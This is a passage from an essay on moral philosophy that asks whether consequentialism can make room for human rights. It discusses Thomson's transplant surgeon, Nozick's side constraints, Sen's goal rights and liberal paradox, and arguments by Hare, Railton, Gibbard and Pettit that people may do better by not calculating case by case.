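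Thomson denies that the patients have a right that the surgeon save them. She considers a driver whose brakes have failed and who must hit either Lewis or Michael. Each has an equally strong right that the driver not kill him, so the driver may toss a coin. On Thomson's account, if Alfred, who needs the heart, had a right that the surgeon save him, it would be as strong as the young man's right not to be killed, because each would die without the heart. The surgeon could then toss a coin to decide whether to kill the young man, which Thomson thinks he clearly may not do. Bert, another patient, would die without a new kidney, while the young man can live with one kidney. If Bert had a right to be saved, it would be stronger than the young man's right to keep the kidney, and the surgeon could take it by force.

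This argument depends on her view that the strength of a right varies only with how much its holder stands to lose. Someone who believes in a human right to health care could reject that view and hold that rights to help are weaker than rights against harm. They could also say that the right covers only the treatment a fair health system can provide, which does not include other people's body parts. The five would then have a claim to the surgeon's help but not to the young man's heart.

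It is also unclear why it matters what the six would have agreed to, because the young man has in fact refused. Thomson believes people ought to give blood, but this does not make it permissible to take their blood against their will.

### Raising the number to a million

MacAskill and colleagues then ask what the critics would say if scientists could grow a million organs from one donor, but only by a procedure that kills him. An absolutist, who believes some rights never give way, must let a million people die. A moderate, who believes rights give way when enough is at stake, can allow the killing but has to defend a threshold.

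Thomson is willing to accept much of the absolutist's position. She suggests that a benefit justifies infringing a right only if at least one person's own gain would be enough, without adding up gains to different people. Killing one person to save one other is wrong, so on this view killing one to save a billion is also wrong. She suspects that people who hesitate at such numbers are thinking that the victim ought to volunteer. But she admits that the view is very strong, and she rests none of her later argument on it. The view also implies that we may not cause one person pain to spare a billion people similar pain, which is difficult to accept.

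Gewirth defends an absolute right with a case in which terrorists will destroy a city with nuclear weapons unless a lawyer named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth thinks Abrams must refuse, and that if the city is destroyed, the terrorists are responsible for the deaths because their action comes between his refusal and the explosion. He compares this to the riots and deaths that followed Martin Luther King's demonstrations, which some people blamed on King but for which Gewirth holds King's opponents responsible.

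This gives the sheriff a good answer, since he can say that the rioters would be responsible for any deaths. It does not help the surgeon, because his patients die of disease, without anyone else's action intervening. Gewirth also accepts that we must save people when we can do so at no comparable cost. He could reply that we may not protect one right by violating another that is at least as important, but the dispute is over whether this still holds when a million lives are at stake.

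Absolutists also have trouble with risk. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that the procedure has only a tiny chance of killing the donor and is certain to save millions. Forbidding it seems absurd. An absolutist could say that people have an absolute right only against acts that are likely to kill them, but she would then have to say how likely, so she would need a threshold too.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that the moderate is incoherent to forbid killing one person to save five but allow it to save a million, since both killings sacrifice an innocent person for the greater good. But a reason can be strong without outweighing every other reason. A promise to have lunch with a friend is a good reason not to go to the cinema instead, but not a good enough reason to leave an injured child by the road.

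They also object that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. Any exact voting age is arbitrary too, yet a toddler is clearly too young to vote and a forty-year-old is not. A greater problem for moderates is that they have no agreed way to work out even roughly where the threshold lies. A utilitarian can at least say that the killing becomes right once its benefits outweigh its harms.

Most people understand human rights as moderates do, as resisting ordinary trade-offs without all being absolute. Premise 1 requires no more than this. A moderate who would let the surgeon kill to save a million, but not to save five, still thinks killing is sometimes wrong even when it would have the best outcome. The million-lives case is therefore a good argument against absolute rights, but not against the objection to act-consequentialism.

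An act-consequentialist who accepts the argument's conclusion has to give up rights that limit the pursuit of the best outcome. She could still say that people have rights by adopting Mill's definition. The young man would then have a right because society ought to protect people like him from surgeons, even if this particular surgeon would act rightly in killing him. Most defenders of human rights would find this too weak, since the right would not give the surgeon a decisive reason to refrain when killing was best. But the argument does not prove that people have stronger rights. Someone who is sure that the surgeon should kill can reject premise 1, and critics can appeal only to an intuition she already distrusts.

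Rule-consequentialists can accept premise 1, because they reject the view that the best act is never wrong. Dworkin himself thought that a theory of this kind could provide for institutional rights. If officials must protect a person's freedom to speak whatever the effect on collective goals, she has an institutional right to it, even if officials have that duty only because it raises average welfare in the long run.

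## Counting violations of rights among the bad outcomes

Act-consequentialists hold that the act with the best outcome is never wrong, but they can measure outcomes by more than well-being. They can count the violation of a right as bad in itself, apart from the suffering or death it causes. If a murder is as bad as ten deaths from disease, for example, the surgeon makes things worse by killing one patient to save five.

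Counting violations among the bad outcomes also explains why it is wrong for a policeman to read a woman's diary for amusement, even if he never gets caught. She is no less happy, but the violation of her privacy makes the outcome worse. The weight given to a violation gives moderates a threshold at which the right gives way. If a murder counts as ten deaths, the surgeon may kill one patient to save eleven, though the choice of ten still has to be justified.

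### A utilitarianism of rights

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick considered a theory on which we should minimise rights violations, giving more weight to serious ones. He called it a "utilitarianism of rights" because it has the same structure as utilitarianism but aims to minimise violations instead of maximising happiness.

Nozick objected that we would still have to violate one person's rights whenever this prevented enough violations by others. His example was much like the sheriff's, in which punishing an innocent man would calm a murderous mob. If the mob would kill thirty people, making murder count for more does not help the innocent man, since the extra weight applies to the thirty murders as well as to his.

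The result is the same in the hijacked plane case. A utilitarian of rights would compare 150 killings by the state with 1,150 by the hijackers and order the pilots to fire, which the German judges said no law may allow.

Pettit (2001), in *Non-consequentialism and Political Philosophy*, points out that this problem is more serious for states than for individuals. A private person can rarely prevent violations by committing one, but a state often can. It might best protect free speech overall by silencing a fascist group that is about to make minorities afraid to speak. It might also detain or intimidate people before they harm others. Montesquieu thought there were cases where "a veil has to be drawn, for a moment, over liberty". Counting violations among the bad outcomes therefore weakens people's rights most against the state, which is where human rights are supposed to protect them.

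### Side constraints

Nozick's alternative was to treat rights as side constraints. Someone who accepts a side constraint rules out every act that would violate it, then chooses the remaining act that best serves her goals. She follows the instruction "Don't use people in specified ways". Another person might care about the same right but try to minimise the number of times anyone uses people in those ways, and only that person has a reason to punish the innocent man.

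Nozick explained side constraints by comparing people with tools. Suppose a neighbour lends you a drill on condition that you never use it on concrete unless you would gain a great deal. The condition limits what you may do, but the drill is still a tool, even for use on concrete. Nozick thought that something stops being a tool in some respect only when the limit on using it that way cannot be overridden. But he also left open whether we may violate a side constraint to avoid a "catastrophic moral horror". If we may, then by his own comparison people remain tools for preventing catastrophes.

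Side constraints also have a drawback, which Nozick illustrated with what he called the ultraminimal state. This state forbids private individuals to use force except in immediate self-defence, but protects only those who buy its protection, which leaves people who cannot pay exposed to attack. Nozick argued that supporting such a state out of concern for rights is inconsistent only if the aim is to minimise violations. Someone might instead believe that taxing one person to protect another violates a right, while failing to protect someone does not. Nozick added that this position could be consistent and still be unacceptable.

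Most defenders of human rights would not accept that rights are only constraints, because they expect states to protect people from attack as well as refrain from attacking them. They can treat rights as both constraints and goals, as Nozick allowed. Richard Arneson, in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), criticises Nozick for moving from "to some extent" to "entirely". Even if we may not use people for others' benefit in some ways, it does not follow that we may never do so, for instance by taxing them.

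### Why not minimise the violations?

Nozick himself asked whether side constraints are irrational. If violating rights is so bad, we would expect the right act to be the one that leads to the fewest violations. But a sheriff who accepts a side constraint against killing the innocent must refuse to commit one murder even though refusing will lead to thirty.

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, gave this puzzle its best-known statement, though he was not defending consequentialism. He thinks it is fairly easy to explain why people need not always produce the best outcome, since they have their own lives and projects, but much harder to explain why they should sometimes be forbidden to produce it. He calls such prohibitions "agent-centred restrictions". Philippa Foot suggested that the puzzle arises only for people who assume that we can rank whole states of affairs from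 best to worst. Scheffler replied that it comes from the ordinary idea that it is rational, other things being equal, to choose the option that better achieves one's goal.

Nozick's answer was the separateness of persons, but the mob's thirty victims are separate persons too.

Frances Kamm offered a better answer. If the sheriff may hang an innocent man to prevent thirty murders, then others may kill any of us for that purpose. If he may not, everyone has a higher status, including the thirty whom the mob will kill. They have that status even if the mob ignores it, so hanging the man would not give anyone more of it. Shelly Kagan responded that we could also value the status of being someone whom others must go to great lengths to save, and the thirty would have more of that status if the sheriff had to hang the man to save them. Kamm's answer shows that a side constraint need not be irrational,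 but we need a further reason to think that people have the status she describes.

Others defend constraints on the state by saying that officials allowed to violate rights for good ends would abuse that power, or that citizens need to know they do not live at the state's mercy. As Pettit notes, these are claims about consequences. A consequentialist can accept both, and neither supports the view that rights are constraints whatever the consequences.

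Pettit's earlier paper *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000) made the puzzle harder to avoid. Suppose I judge that I ought to be non-violent in a certain situation.

1. I must then judge that anyone in the same situation ought to be non-violent, since nothing depends on my being me.
2. To judge that an act is right is to have a reason to prefer that it happen.
3. I therefore have a reason to prefer that *anyone* in this situation be non-violent.
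4. Sometimes I can best satisfy that preference by being violent myself, for example by threatening people who would otherwise attack others.
5. If I still refuse, I seem to be treating my own conduct as special, which goes against the spirit of the first step.

Pettit thinks that non-consequentialists can escape by treating "right" like "prudent". If it is prudent for you to sell your house, that gives you a reason to prefer that you sell it, but it gives me none. Similarly, if it is right for you to be non-violent, that would give only you a reason to prefer that you are. Pettit considers this a serious drawback, though not a decisive one. We usually suppose that when someone else does the right thing, the rest of us have some reason to be glad of it.

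### Sen's goal rights

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen tried to combine consequentialism with rights in *Rights and Agency* (1982). In what he called a goal rights system, fulfilling rights makes a state of affairs better and violating them makes it worse, and we judge actions partly by how they affect the fulfilment and violation of rights. Well-being can also count.

In Sen's main example, a gang of racists plans to beat up Ali, a London shopkeeper, at a lonely spot that evening. His friend Donna finds out, but she does not know where he will be and the police do not believe her. She can find out only by breaking into the room of another man, Charles, to read a message Ali has left him. Sen thinks that she should break in. An ordinary utilitarian might have to weigh the gang's enjoyment against Ali's injuries, which seems the wrong way to decide. If Donna treats Charles's right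 as an absolute constraint, she has to leave Ali to the gang. In a goal rights system, she can reason that a beating is a much worse violation than a break-in.

The example is a good argument against absolute constraints, but many people who believe in constraints can agree with Sen about it. On Thomson's account, for instance, Donna may infringe Charles's weaker right because Ali stands to lose so much more. To separate the views, suppose the gang is instead planning two burglaries, which Donna can prevent only by burgling Charles. If only the number and seriousness of the violations matter, she should do it. Most people would think Charles could reasonably object.

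Sen's system also covers more than protection from other people. Gotoh takes up his proposal in *A Coherent Goals-Rights System in the Light of Political Liberalism* and stresses that people with the same right may differ greatly in how far they can exercise it. A man who cannot walk has little use for a right to vote if he cannot get to the polling station. If fulfilling rights is a goal, the state has a reason to help him get there, whereas a side constraint requires only that nobody stop him.

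### Rankings that differ from person to person

Sen allowed people to consider their own position when they evaluate a state of affairs. The sheriff could then say that, from his position, the outcome in which *he* hangs an innocent man is worse than the one in which a mob kills thirty. Philosophers call such a ranking agent-relative.

Suppose the sheriff counts a murder that he commits as fifty times as bad as a murder by anyone else. He should refuse to hang the man if the mob would otherwise kill thirty people, but he should give in if it would kill sixty. A journalist who is watching has no such reason to give the sheriff's act extra weight. She compares one murder with thirty and should hope that he hangs the man, even though he ought not to. This is strange, but by Pettit's argument, people who believe in side constraints may have to accept something similar.

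The sheriff's ranking of outcomes needs a further refinement. Suppose a man has poisoned five people and now regrets it, but can get the antidote only by murdering a guard. If he merely wants to have committed as few murders as possible, he should kill the guard, since he will then have committed one murder instead of five. To avoid this conclusion, he has to give extra weight to the murder he would commit now, so the ranking must differ from one time to another as well as from one person to another.

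It is doubtful that such a theory is still consequentialist. Scheffler defines act-consequentialism by an impersonal ranking of outcomes, which does not vary with the situation of the person who uses it. Pettit similarly requires consequentialists to rank outcomes by values that everyone can share. But an agent who follows Sen's suggestion still compares outcomes and chooses the best one by her own ranking, so we could use the word "consequentialist" more broadly.

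The broader use of "consequentialism" is a problem because it includes almost every moral theory. An absolutist can count her own violations as infinitely bad, and then always choose the "best" outcome without violating a right. Nozick foresaw this move and thought a careful definition should exclude such "gimmicky" conversions of constraints into goals. If they count as consequentialist, the claim that consequentialism is compatible with rights is true but uninteresting.

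The broader theory also loses much of consequentialism's appeal. Scheffler thinks that utilitarianism has survived its critics largely because it seems so plausible that doing what is best overall is always permissible. If the sheriff and the journalist rank outcomes differently, and neither is mistaken, there may be no outcome that is best overall. The sheriff's theory then faces the same puzzle as side constraints, since we still need to know why a murder he commits should count for so much more than one the mob commits.

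### Two small liberties and one book

Anyone who wants to include rights in a ranking of outcomes also has to decide what to do when everyone would prefer that a right go unexercised. Sen had discovered this problem earlier, in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He imagined two men, usually called Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

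| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prude's preferences** | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| **Lewd's preferences** | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather suffer through the book himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would rather Prude had to read it.

Suppose we want to rank the three outcomes from the point of view of society, and to give each man a small liberty.

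1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business. He prefers that nobody read it, so this is better than Prude reading it.
2. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business. He prefers to read it, so this is better than nobody reading it.
3. Both men prefer that Prude read it than that Lewd read it. If an outcome is better whenever everyone prefers it, Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it.

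It follows that Prude reading the book is better than Lewd reading it, which is better than nobody reading it, which is better than Prude reading it. Each outcome is worse than one of the others, so someone who must always choose the best outcome cannot choose.

The problem can also arise with more than one book. Suppose Ann may decide between outcomes *w* and *x*, and Bob between *y* and *z*. Ann prefers *w* to *x*, and Bob prefers *y* to *z*. If everyone, including Ann and Bob, also prefers *x* to *y* and *z* to *w*, then *w* is better than *x*, *x* than *y*, *y* than *z*, and *z* than *w*. Sen proved that no method of ranking outcomes can work for every possible set of preferences if it follows unanimous preferences and lets at least two people each decide between at least one pair of outcomes.

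The Pareto principle holds that an outcome is better if everyone prefers it. It is a modest principle, and anyone who judges outcomes only by how well they satisfy people's preferences has to accept it. Sen's result therefore shows that such a person cannot also guarantee even two trivial liberties. A consequentialist can respond by giving less weight to meddlesome preferences, such as Prude's wish to control what Lewd reads, as Dworkin recommended for similar reasons. But she must then be willing to call an outcome better even though everyone likes it less.

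*Anarchy, State and Utopia* argues instead that rights should not be part of the social ranking at all. If Nozick has a right to choose between living in New York and living in Massachusetts, and chooses Massachusetts, society should no longer consider any outcome in which he lives in New York. Rights remove options, and society may rank whatever is left. On this view, once Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, society has no alternatives left to rank. Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, agrees that Sen's theorem depends on a misleading picture of liberty, and argues that Sen's later defence of it fails.

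This avoids the cycle, but there is another outcome that both men prefer. They could sign a contract in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. Someone would have to enforce it by checking what two adults read in private, which liberals have good reason to dislike.

Changing the account of freedom does not necessarily help either. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* (List 2004) shows that a version of the paradox affects the republican conception of freedom that Pettit defends. According to Mapping Ignorance, Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can return even if we allow people to describe the same options differently.

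### Human rights "impacts" in business

The UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, seem to treat rights as outcomes. Under Principle 13, companies should avoid causing or contributing to "adverse human rights impacts". In 2012 the UN human rights office explained that such an impact occurs when an action "removes or reduces" someone's ability to enjoy her human rights.

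Birchall (2019), in *The Consequentialism of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, argues that under this definition only the result of an action matters. Lawyers usually speak of violations, such as slavery, which a company either commits or does not. But people can also lose access to food or housing by degrees, through decisions that no list of forbidden acts would include. Agricultural companies helped cause the 2008 food crisis by switching to biofuel crops, although growing such crops is not wrong in itself. Birchall calls the standard negative act consequentialism, under which companies must avoid bad results but need not produce the best ones.

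Birchall's reading makes sense of the word "reduces", but there is weaker evidence that the drafters intended it. The Principles never mention consequentialism, and many lawyers take "impact" to mean much the same as "violation". Birchall relies partly on the academic writings of John Ruggie, who drafted the Principles and worried about the growing power of corporations.

The reading also makes companies responsible for a great deal. A baker who raises his prices makes it slightly harder for someone to buy bread. If thousands of companies switch to biofuel, it may be impossible to show that any one of them affected anyone's meals. Birchall admits that such links can be hard to prove, and thinks the ambition of the standard helps to explain why Ruggie relied on social expectations rather than binding law.

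Even on Birchall's reading, the Principles differ from a utilitarianism of rights. According to the official commentary on Principle 11, a company cannot offset a failure to respect human rights by doing good elsewhere. A company that uses forced labour in one factory therefore cannot defend itself by showing that it drove a rival with ten such factories out of business. It has to stop and make amends to the workers it forced. Results determine whether the company has harmed someone's rights, but it cannot answer only for the net total of good and bad results.

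### How the change performs on the four tests

If violations of rights count as bad enough, consequentialism can rule out violating a right for the sake of ordinary gains. This does not rule out violating one right to prevent more violations of the same kind. An agent-relative ranking of outcomes solves this problem, but it is questionable whether someone who uses one is still a consequentialist.

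Counting violations among the bad outcomes helps consequentialism explain why human rights are universal. Murdering a hermit whom nobody would miss is as much a violation as murdering a celebrity, so a consequentialist who counts violations need not show that protecting the hermit benefits anyone else.

Counting violations of rights among the bad outcomes does less well at explaining why a right is owed to its holder. If the sheriff aims to keep the number of murders low, the innocent man is one possible victim among thirty-one, and the sheriff has no duty to him beyond those he has to the others. An agent-relative ranking of outcomes does give the sheriff a special reason not to kill this man, but that reason seems to be about the sheriff's own record, when it ought to be about the man.

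Counting violations has the most trouble with the test of whether people have rights for the right reason. Mill started from interests such as security and tried to show why society should protect them, whereas a consequentialist who counts violations must already know what rights people have and how bad it is to violate each one. If she says that violations are bad *because* people have rights, she agrees with Quinn that the rights come first and that good outcomes do not explain them. If she says that violations are bad and gives no further reason, she is open to Bentham's complaint of "flat assertion".

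## Why an individual who wants the best outcome should not calculate about rights

An act-consequentialist can also keep her ranking of outcomes but change how people decide. If hanging an innocent man to prevent thirty murders has the best outcome, she still thinks it is the right act. But she wants sheriffs to refuse such hangings without calculating the outcomes, because she expects sheriffs who calculate to do more harm overall.

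### An old distinction

Utilitarians separated the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure long before philosophers had those terms. Bentham wrote in 1789 that he did not expect people to add up pleasures and pains before every moral judgement. Mill accused his critics of confusing "the rule of action with the motive of it". He compared moral rules to the Nautical Almanac, which astronomers calculate in advance so that sailors need not do so at sea. Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), added that the standard of rightness need not be "the end at which we consciously aim". If people create more happiness by acting from affection or honesty than by aiming at everyone's happiness, utilitarians should prefer that they act from those motives.

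These remarks did not stop critics from treating act-utilitarianism as a set of instructions. Frey recalls that in the 1960s and 1970s many utilitarians answered the objections with new kinds of rule-utilitarianism, which critics soon attacked too. Bales instead defended act-utilitarianism. In his paper, an early version of which he presented in 1969, he remarks that writers on ethics usually belong to one of two camps, one insisting that people follow rules and the other recommending that they maximise intrinsic value. His distinction allows someone to belong to both, by holding that producing the most value makes an act right and that people who want to act rightly should usually follow rules.

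Bales used the distinction against paradoxes as well as practical difficulties. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, describes a well-known paradox in which a utilitarian who had to calculate before every act could never act, because she would first have to decide how long to spend deciding, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Railton answers that she can avoid the regress by habitually giving more time to some decisions than to others, depending on how important and how predictable they seem.

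Bales's distinction alone gives no reason to think that people who respect rights bring about better outcomes than people who calculate. Whether they do depends on what human beings are like.

### Hare's archangel

R. M. Hare developed the distinction most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981), where he described two kinds of moral thinking. In intuitive thinking, a person applies fairly simple principles that she learned growing up, and feels guilty if she breaks them. In critical thinking, she sets her intuitions aside and asks which option would best satisfy the preferences of everyone affected.

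Hare imagined an archangel who knows all the facts, thinks instantly and never favours himself. The archangel needs only critical thinking. At the other extreme is what Hare called a prole, after the working class in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The prole's human weaknesses are so great that he cannot think critically at all and must get his principles from other people. Everyone else falls in between. Most of the time we should think intuitively, but we need critical thinking to choose our principles and to decide what to do when they conflict.

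Hare placed rights at the intuitive level. Critical thinking determines which rights people should recognise, and people then treat those rights as settled. His earlier paper *What Is Wrong with Slavery* (1979) illustrates this with two imaginary neighbouring islands. On Juba, the law protects slaves from cruelty and they live fairly well, while on Camaica people are free but destitute. Hare conceded that a utilitarian could not condemn slavery on Juba as described. But he denied that this should weaken anyone's opposition to slavery, because nobody who knows how people treat those they own should expect to find such an island.

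Many slaveholders in the American South claimed to live on something like Juba. They said their slaves were better off than Northern factory workers, and some probably believed it. A person who accepts slavery only where it benefits everyone has to judge whether it does, and the people with the most power to act on that judgement had the strongest motive to get it wrong. Someone who believes that nobody may own another person does not have to make that judgement.

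Frey objects that we can only guess which principles would do best. This objection applies to Hare's method in general, but it has little force here, because we do not need exact estimates to know that banning slavery is better than letting benevolent people own slaves.

### Why an apparent exception is probably not a real one

We can make the argument from error more exact. Suppose that violating a right does a net amount of good *G* if the case is a real exception, and a net amount of harm *L* if it is not. Let *p* be the probability that the exception is real. The expected gain from the violation is *pG*, and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. The violation is worth the risk only if the expected gain is larger, which means that

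*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

In the surgeon's case, with invented numbers, *G* is 4 lives if he has judged correctly, because he kills one patient and saves five. If he is mistaken, perhaps because the organs do not match or the five would have recovered anyway, the young man dies for nothing, so *L* is 1 life. The break-even probability is 1 / (4 + 1), or 20 per cent.

It may seem easy for a good surgeon to be more than 20 per cent sure. But his confidence ought to depend on how common real exceptions are. Suppose that only 1 in every 1,000 tempting cases is a real exception. The surgeon spots 95 per cent of the real ones, and mistakes 5 per cent of the others for exceptions. These would be his results over 100,000 tempting cases:

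| | Real exceptions | Other cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **He thinks killing is best** | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| **He thinks killing is not best** | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

When he concludes that he should kill, he is right in 95 cases out of 5,090, or about 2 per cent of the time. He is usually wrong because real exceptions are so rare, just as most positive results on an accurate test for a very rare disease are false alarms. If the surgeon acted on his conclusion every time, he would save 380 lives in the real exceptions and lose 4,995 in the other cases. He would do far better if he never considered killing a patient.

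The result depends on how often he raises false alarms and how common real exceptions are. Acting on the real exceptions he spots gains 380 lives. That gain would be cancelled out by 380 false alarms among the 99,900 other cases, a rate of about 0.4 per cent. If his false alarms were rarer than that, he would save more lives by acting on his judgement than by always refusing. Even with 5 per cent false alarms, the same would be true if more than about 1 tempting case in 77 were a real exception. This helps to explain why people should not be equally rigid about every claim. They often have a good reason to cancel a lunch, they usually recognise one when they have it, and little harm results if they are mistaken.

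A surgeon could ask a colleague to check for false alarms, but the colleague would tend to make the same mistakes, because he would look at the same scans and feel sorry for the same dying patients. If the colleague made mistakes at the same rate but independently, both would wrongly approve a killing in only 0.25 per cent of the other cases. When both approved, the exception would then be real more than a quarter of the time, which is above the break-even point.

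Raising the stakes also changes the result. If killing one person would save a million, the break-even probability is about one in a million, and a 2 per cent chance is far more than enough. To forbid the killing on grounds of error alone, a consequentialist must think that false alarms about catastrophes are even more common than false alarms about transplants. She has some reason to think so, since a person who wants to justify torture can always imagine a larger bomb. But she has no guarantee that the probability of a claim being true falls as fast as the claimed stakes rise. The rights she derives from human error therefore give way at some point, as moderates believe rights do. That point depends on how much we can trust people who say that the stakes are high.

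The example shows that someone can be very good at identifying exceptions and still be wrong nearly every time he thinks he has found one. It cannot prove that people should never act on such judgements, because nobody knows the true rates for surgeons, sheriffs or anyone else.

Applying the formula to each case would require the surgeon to be only 2 per cent confident in a judgement that seems to him obviously correct. Each of the 5,090 cases looks to him like one of the 95, and if someone reminds him of the odds, he can point to details that make this patient different. He will probably do better if he settles the question in advance, when nobody is dying, and does not reopen it.

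### What a sophisticated consequentialist is like

If the rightness of an act depends on its actual results, a surgeon who always refuses to kill acts wrongly in the 100 cases where he should kill. A surgeon who follows his own calculations acts wrongly in 5,000 cases, because he kills in 4,995 where he should not and refuses in 5 where he should kill. An act-consequentialist therefore has reason to want surgeons to be disposed always to refuse, even though she knows this will sometimes lead them to act wrongly.

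Railton thinks she should accept this. He distinguishes subjective consequentialism, on which people should decide what to do by working out which act would have the best outcome, from objective consequentialism, on which the best outcome is only the standard for whether an act is right. A "sophisticated consequentialist" tries to lead a life that meets the objective standard, and decides in whatever way serves that aim. A consequentialist who insisted on calculating even when it led to worse results would contradict her own theory.

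He illustrates this with a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. A coach tells him he will win more if he thinks less about winning and more about playing. He learns to enjoy the game for its own sake, and his results improve. The player has not deceived himself, because he can admit at any time that he would have given up the change if it had made him play worse. Similarly, a timid employee may know that he will lose his nerve if he deliberates about asking for a raise, so he does better to ask without deliberating.

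Railton extends this to rules. Since human perception and reasoning are "liable to a host of biases and errors", people may act rightly more often if they have lasting commitments to rules as well as a commitment to doing what is best. They will miss some chances to do more good, but they would miss more if they assessed the outcome every time.

The commitments have to meet what Railton calls a counterfactual condition. He describes a husband, Juan, who looks after his wife because he loves her, not because he has calculated that this does the most good. But Juan also thinks the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and he would try to live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible. A person can respect rights in the same way. Suppose a woman never reads her husband's letters, simply because they are his. She might still stop believing that the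 police should stay out of family homes if she learned how much violence this concealed. Consequences can change her view about which rights people should recognise, even though she does not weigh them each time she could read a letter.

Railton's account differs from rule-consequentialism. Suppose the woman's husband has written down where he has hidden a kidnapped child, and she does not look because she never reads his letters. A rule-consequentialist may be able to say that she acted rightly, if the best rules have no exception for such cases. Railton would say that she had a good disposition but acted wrongly. He rejects rule-consequentialism because it might require someone to follow the best rules even when hardly anyone else does and the result is a disaster.

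Some philosophers think that a moral theory must be one that people could openly teach and follow. Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity whenever people fail to think like Kant, who based morality on duty. A consequentialist would then have reason to convert everyone to Kant's view, and even to make people forget consequentialism. Railton denies that this would refute consequentialism, because whether a theory is true is a separate question from whether people should believe it. He thinks that requiring a theory to be openly teachable would beg the question, since it would exempt the teaching of moral theories from assessment by its consequences. The case for respecting rights does not depend on this reply, because sheriffs and surgeons can understand the argument from error and still follow the policy it supports.

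### Human rights without small print

If people should have firm commitments, a consequentialist must still say which ones. Gibbard (1984), in *Utilitarianism and Human Rights*, considers protections that liberal democracies recognise and human rights advocates hope to extend to everyone. They include freedom from slavery and cruelty, freedom from arbitrary execution, imprisonment and loss of property or livelihood, and freedom of religion, inquiry and expression.

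The blog post *Gibbard on Utilitarian Rights* (2006) quotes Gibbard's main argument. He supposes that violations of core human rights mostly reduce the general good. There may be exceptions, but people will disagree about what they are, even after careful investigation. Even if people agreed on a few, a principle that omitted them might have a much stronger natural appeal than one that was "meticulously qualified". A utilitarian who believes all this should accept principles of human rights, argue for them in public and strengthen her own commitment to them.

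The claim about appeal adds to the argument from error. Suppose a utilitarian knows that torture would be justified in one tempting case out of a thousand. She could teach interrogators a simple ban, or a ban with an exception for cases where torture would save many lives. Under the simple ban, suppose 1 per cent of interrogators give in to temptation, causing about 10 pointless acts of torture. Under the qualified ban, suppose they recognise the real exception 95 per cent of the time but wrongly claim it in 5 per cent of the other cases, causing about 50. The exception then adds about 40 pointless acts of torture, but it also means that interrogators almost always use torture in the one case where it works. The simple ban is better unless torture in that case does more than forty times as much good as one pointless act does harm. Preventing a bomb attack on a crowded station might do that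 much good, so a utilitarian who prefers the simple ban has to believe that real exceptions are rarer than one in a thousand, or that interrogators are worse at identifying them.

Gibbard's list suggests that simplicity is not equally valuable for every right. It includes freedom from all cruelty, but freedom only from *arbitrary* imprisonment and execution. No society could do without prisons, so a simple rule against imprisoning anyone would be useless, and courts have to decide which imprisonments are arbitrary. Few people think that a society needs some cruelty or slavery, so little is lost by banning them outright.

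Gray (1984) begins *Indirect Utility and Fundamental Rights* with the view that no project could be more misguided than deriving rights from utility. He reports the charge that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons and the worry that enough small gains to many people can always justify a terrible loss to a few.

These complaints apply to a utilitarian who aims directly at the largest total. Gray draws on an older tradition, which holds that people promote welfare best by pursuing it indirectly. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume pointed out that the public may suffer when a good man repays a great fortune to a miser, but that everyone benefits from a general practice of respecting property. Mill wrote in *A System of Logic* that happiness is "the justification, and ought to be the controller, of all ends", but not the only end. On this approach, a utilitarian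 can accept rights that limit the pursuit of welfare, because people who accept no such limits end up with less welfare.

Pursuing the best outcome indirectly only partly answers the complaint about multitudes. An official who respects a prisoner's right not to be tortured will not ask how many people would enjoy a small benefit if he tortured her. But we still use the total to decide which rights to recognise, and small gains to many people count at that stage too. Gray's utilitarian therefore has to rely on the claim that rights which protect vital interests lead to a larger total.

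### Benefits that disappear when people calculate

Hare's archangel makes no mistakes, so none of the arguments from error apply to him. His false-alarm rate is zero, so every apparent exception is real and the probability *p* is 100 per cent. He should therefore violate a right whenever doing so would bring any net gain. Some philosophers have argued that even he would have a reason not to calculate.

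D. H. Hodgson's *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), which Gray calls pioneering, examined a society of act-utilitarians who never make mistakes and know this about each other. Suppose a woman in this society promises to meet a man at noon. She will come only if coming is best, regardless of her promise. Coming is best mainly if he expects her, since otherwise he will not be there. But he has no reason to expect her unless he already thinks that coming will be best. The promise gives neither of them a new reason to come, so people in this society cannot rely on promises, although nobody is selfish or misinformed. The conclusion is controversial. David Lewis replied that people who know how useful it is to rely on one another could go on doing so, just as drivers keep to one side of the road because everyone expects it.

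Philip Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan identified a wider class of such benefits in *Restrictive Consequentialism* (1986). A restrictive consequentialist judges options by their consequences but thinks people should limit how much they calculate. Pettit and Brennan call some benefits "calculatively elusive" because people cannot get them by calculating each act. Spontaneity is an example, because a person who works out whether a spontaneous remark would be best can no longer make one. They call other benefits "calculatively vulnerable" because people lose them even if they act from habit and merely monitor whether the habit still produces good results. Someone who is always ready to abandon a friend when loyalty stops producing good results gives that friend little loyalty, even if that moment never comes.

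Pettit applied this idea to rights in *The Consequentialist Can Recognise Rights* (1988). We can set out the argument as follows.

1. It is good for a person to be able to count on others to leave her alone in certain matters, such as her body, her home and her opinions.
2. If someone decides each time whether leaving her alone would be for the best, she cannot count on it, because his restraint depends on how the calculation turns out.
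3. He can therefore give her this benefit only by not deciding the matter in that way.
4. If the benefit is large enough, a consequentialist has reason to stop calculating about whether to respect her in these matters.

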